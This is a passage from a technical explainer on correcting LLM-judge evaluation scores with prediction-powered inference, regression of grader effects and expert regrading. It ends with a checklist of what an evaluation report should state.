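The correction formula uses the experts' grades only to estimate the judge's error rates. But if the experts graded a random sample of the candidate's answers, the share they passed is also an unbiased estimate of the candidate's score. *Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) uses the grades as evidence about both the judge's errors and the candidate's score. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) introduced the method for scientific data in general and proved that its intervals are valid without any assumptions about the system that makes the predictions.

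Suppose experts grade a random sample of 200 of model A's answers and pass 62 of them (31%), while the judge passes 80 of the same 200 (40%). The judge's pass rate is nine points too high on the sample. If the judge passes 42% of the 1,000 answers that no expert has read, PPI subtracts the nine points and gives 33%.

A refined version, PPI++, adds a weight w:

estimate = experts' rate on the sample + w × (judge's rate on the other answers − judge's rate on the sample)

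The bracket measures whether the sample was harder than the rest, based on the judge's scores. A weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI, and a weight of 0 ignores the judge. PPI++ uses the weight that minimizes the variance, about 0.6 here, which would give an estimate of 32.2%. If the judge is nearly useless, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the experts' grades. This makes PPI++ much safer than a formula that divides by J.

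For 200 expert grades and 1,000 other judge grades, model A's error rates imply these standard errors:

| Method | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|
| Experts' 200 grades alone | 3.3 |
| Correction formula | 3.4 |
| PPI | 2.8 |
| PPI++ | 2.4 |

The correction formula does slightly worse than ignoring the judge. Lee and colleagues found a similar result on real data from Chatbot Arena, where people vote between two models' replies. None of the seven judges they tested was accurate enough for the formula to beat the same number of human grades used alone, but GPT-4.1 mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, another chat benchmark. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that PPI has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples, provided the experts grade a random sample.

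To see why that condition matters, suppose the evaluator deliberately gives the experts equal numbers of right and wrong answers from model A. The judge accepts 15% of the wrong answers and rejects 5% of the right ones, so its score on this sample is only five points too high. PPI would then correct model A's score from 40% to 35%, instead of to 31%. The correction formula would still give 31%. Lee and colleagues prefer it because sensitivity and specificity don't depend on the mix of right and wrong answers. But the formula also fails if the wrong answers in the sample are unusually obvious, because the judge's specificity then looks higher than it is. An evaluator who can draw a random sample for each candidate should use PPI++, and keep the formula for samples whose mix of right and wrong answers differs from the candidate's.

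PPI++ doesn't make a very poor judge reliable. In Fiedler's biology case, it correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 13.3 points instead of 4.8, and the interval of 8.2 to 18.5 excluded the true lead. Fiedler used a single random split of the questions, so chance may explain part of the error. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests that a judge is worth using with PPI if the squared correlation between its grades and the experts' is at least about 0.4, and too poor to use if it is below 0.2. Model A's judge reaches 0.57. Arawjo's software also requires at least 15 expert labels to report results, but this is a minimum rather than a recommended number.

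To compare two models, an evaluator should have experts grade both models' answers to the same questions if possible. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply PPI to the difference between two systems' scores on each item. The share of expert labels saved is then roughly the squared correlation between the judge's score differences and the experts'. If that correlation is 0.6, the evaluator needs about 36% fewer labels. A judge may grade each model fairly well and still save few labels, because it also has to distinguish the better of two similar answers. Gao and colleagues tested the method on six machine-translation datasets, so the savings on science answers could differ.

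### A limit on the saving for the strongest candidates

A judge helps least with frontier models, which are the ones evaluators most want to test. In *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier*, Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) proved that if a judge's verdicts are no more accurate than the candidate's answers, correcting the judge's scores saves at most half of the expert labels, however many judge grades are collected.

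The proof starts from the squared correlation between the judge's verdicts and the true ones. With unlimited judge grades, the best unbiased method makes each expert label worth 1 ÷ (1 − squared correlation) labels. Dorner and colleagues show that the squared correlation can't exceed 0.5 if the judge agrees with the truth at least half the time but no more often than the candidate is right. The judge then makes at least as many mistakes as the candidate, so its rejections are weak evidence of which answers are wrong.

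A factor of two is the best case. Suppose a candidate is right 80% of the time, and the judge accepts 85% of its right answers and rejects 60% of its wrong ones. The judge grades 80% of answers correctly, yet the squared correlation between its grades and the correct grades is only 0.18. With unlimited judge grades, 200 expert labels would give about the same precision as 243 expert labels alone. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain on MMLU and MT-Bench. It stayed below a factor of two except when leading models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B, and on MMLU it was often far below two.

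The theorem assumes that each grade is either right or wrong, that experts label a random sample of answers, and that the evaluator estimates the judge's bias separately for each candidate. By symmetry, it also applies to weak candidates. If a candidate is wrong 75% of the time, a judge that correctly grades at most 75% of its answers can at best halve the number of expert labels needed.

The assumption most likely to fail in science is that judging is about as hard as answering. A small model with a correct reference answer can grade short answers to questions it couldn't solve, so its verdicts may be far more accurate than the candidate's answers. Under Dorner and colleagues' more general result, which covers such judges, the limit rises from two to eight if the judge makes a quarter as many mistakes as the candidate. The original limit of two applies mainly to judges without references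 and to research tasks where applying the rubric takes as much expertise as doing the work.

Dorner and colleagues tried two other ways around the limit. Letting the judge give a probability instead of a yes or no helped, but the gain stayed below a factor of two when Llama 3.1 405B judged the stronger Claude 3.5. Dividing the questions into groups and correcting each group separately also rarely gained more than that. Later work on PPI has refined the methods more than it has disputed the limit. Gao and colleagues, for example, treat judges as a way to reduce the number of human labels, not replace them.

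### Estimating grader and model effects together

PPI corrects a score without explaining why the judge was wrong. The UK's AI Security Institute has a method that looks for the reasons. Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, fit one regression to all the grades, from experts and judges alike. For pass-or-fail grades, it could take this form:

log-odds of a pass = baseline + grader effect + model effect + grader-by-model effect

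The grader effect measures whether the judge is more generous than the experts in general. The model effect measures which candidate does better. The last term, an *interaction*, measures whether the judge is more generous to one candidate than to another.

In the earlier example, the judge's odds of passing an answer are about 1.5 times the true odds for model A and 2.0 times for model B. A regression without the interaction term would have to use one ratio for both models. It would then count part of the judge's extra leniency toward B as better performance by B, especially if the judge's grades greatly outnumbered the experts'. The interaction term can also be used to test whether a judge favors its own model family.

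Evaluators can add other terms to the regression. A term for answer length tests for length bias, and a term for each question shows which questions are hard or divide the graders. With several experts and judges, a hierarchical version separates one grader's strictness from a general difference between human and model graders. For scores from 1 to 10, the regression assumes the scores reflect a continuous hidden scale and estimates where on it each score ends and the next begins, so the step from 6 to 7 needn't equal the step from 9 to 10.

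The method is *Bayesian*, meaning it returns a range of possible values for each effect with their probabilities. AISI recommends this because evaluation data are often noisy or scarce. An evaluator can also decide in advance which effects are too small to matter. Dubois and colleagues mention a common limit of 0.18 in either direction on the log-odds scale, or about 4.5 percentage points for a candidate near 50%. If the whole range for the grader effect falls inside those limits, the judge and the experts are equivalent for practical purposes.

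Dubois and colleagues demonstrate all this on simulated data, so their examples show how to use the method but not how well it works with real judges. The regression's estimates may also be wrong if it omits a relevant term, such as one for leniency only towards long answers from one model. PPI needs only a random sample, so it is safer for the published score, while the regression is more useful for finding out what to fix.

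### Sending uncertain answers to people

Experts can also regrade answers where the judge's grade seems uncertain, as in the ten-run test by Deng and colleagues. Their published accuracy figures let readers count the mistakes that remained.

For right-or-wrong grading, the loosest rule for agreement between runs left about 22 wrong machine grades per 100 answers. The strictest rule sent 14 answers per 100 to a person and left about 16 wrong grades. Nearly half of the additional answers it sent had wrong grades, so disagreement between runs was a good sign of a wrong grade. But most of the mistakes remained, because the judge had made them in all ten runs.

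A finer scale required more human review. With five categories, including "partially correct" and "irrelevant", a person had to review 46 of every 100 answers under the strictest rule, and about 19 grades were still wrong.

Selective regrading can also bias a comparison. Dorner and colleagues warn about this for judges that abstain when their confidence is low. If the judge often has low confidence in its grades for one model's answers but makes high-confidence errors on another's, experts will correct mostly the first model's grades. Because the regraded answers aren't a random sample, the evaluator also can't use them to estimate the judge's error rates on the rest.

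Experts can correct for the judge's confident mistakes by also grading a random sample of the answers it was confident about. Suppose a candidate gives 1,000 answers and the judge is unsure about 150. Experts grade all 150 and find 60 right. The judge passes 340 of the other 850. Experts grade a random 170 of the 850 and pass 58, while the judge passed 68 of the same answers. The sample is a fifth of the 850, so the judge has passed about 50 too many overall. The corrected number of right answers is 60 + 340 − 50 = 350, or a score of 35%. Without the sample, the score would have been 40%.

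### What a report must state

According to earlier research that Arawjo cites, only 16% of more than 400 benchmark papers report any statistics. A reader who has to decide whether to believe a judge-based score needs more than a confidence interval, however. Fiedler's checklist covers the correction and its diagnostics, and a full report should state:

- the judge model, its exact version, its settings and the dates of grading, since a model can change behind the same name;
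- the complete prompt, including whether the judge saw a reference answer, a rubric or the candidate's full reasoning;
- the rubric and pass threshold, or a representative sample if the tasks are secret;
- how the evaluator chose the validation sample, how many answers came from each candidate, who graded them, and how well the experts agreed before discussing them;
- the judge's sensitivity and specificity for each candidate, with the counts behind them;
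- the raw score, the corrected score and the method of correction;
- how many answers the candidate gave to each question, and how often the judge graded each answer;
- an interval for each score and for each difference between models, and which sources of uncertainty it includes.

Confidence intervals should treat questions as the sampling unit, because repeated answers to the same question aren't independent evidence. FrontierScience has 60 research tasks, with 30 runs per task. For a model that passes 25% of the 1,800 attempts, the standard error would be about one percentage point if every attempt were independent. If the model always passed some tasks and always failed the others, the repeats would add no information, and the standard error would be 5.6 points. The real figure lies between the two.

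The *bootstrap* is one way to calculate the interval correctly. In each round, a program draws questions at random with replacement, keeping every model's attempts at each question together. It also redraws the expert-graded sample, repeats the correction, and recalculates the scores. After several thousand rounds, the middle 95% of the results form the interval. Fiedler uses this method on subjects with hundreds of questions. In Arawjo's simulations, bootstrap intervals were often unreliable with fewer than 100 items, so a 60-task benchmark needs a method designed for small samples.

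A short report of model A's result could read: "The judge passed 40% of the model's answers to 1,200 questions, with one answer per question. Experts graded a random 200 of these answers. The judge had passed 59 of the 62 they marked right and 21 of the 138 they marked wrong. The corrected score is 31% (PPI++, 95% interval 26% to 36%)."
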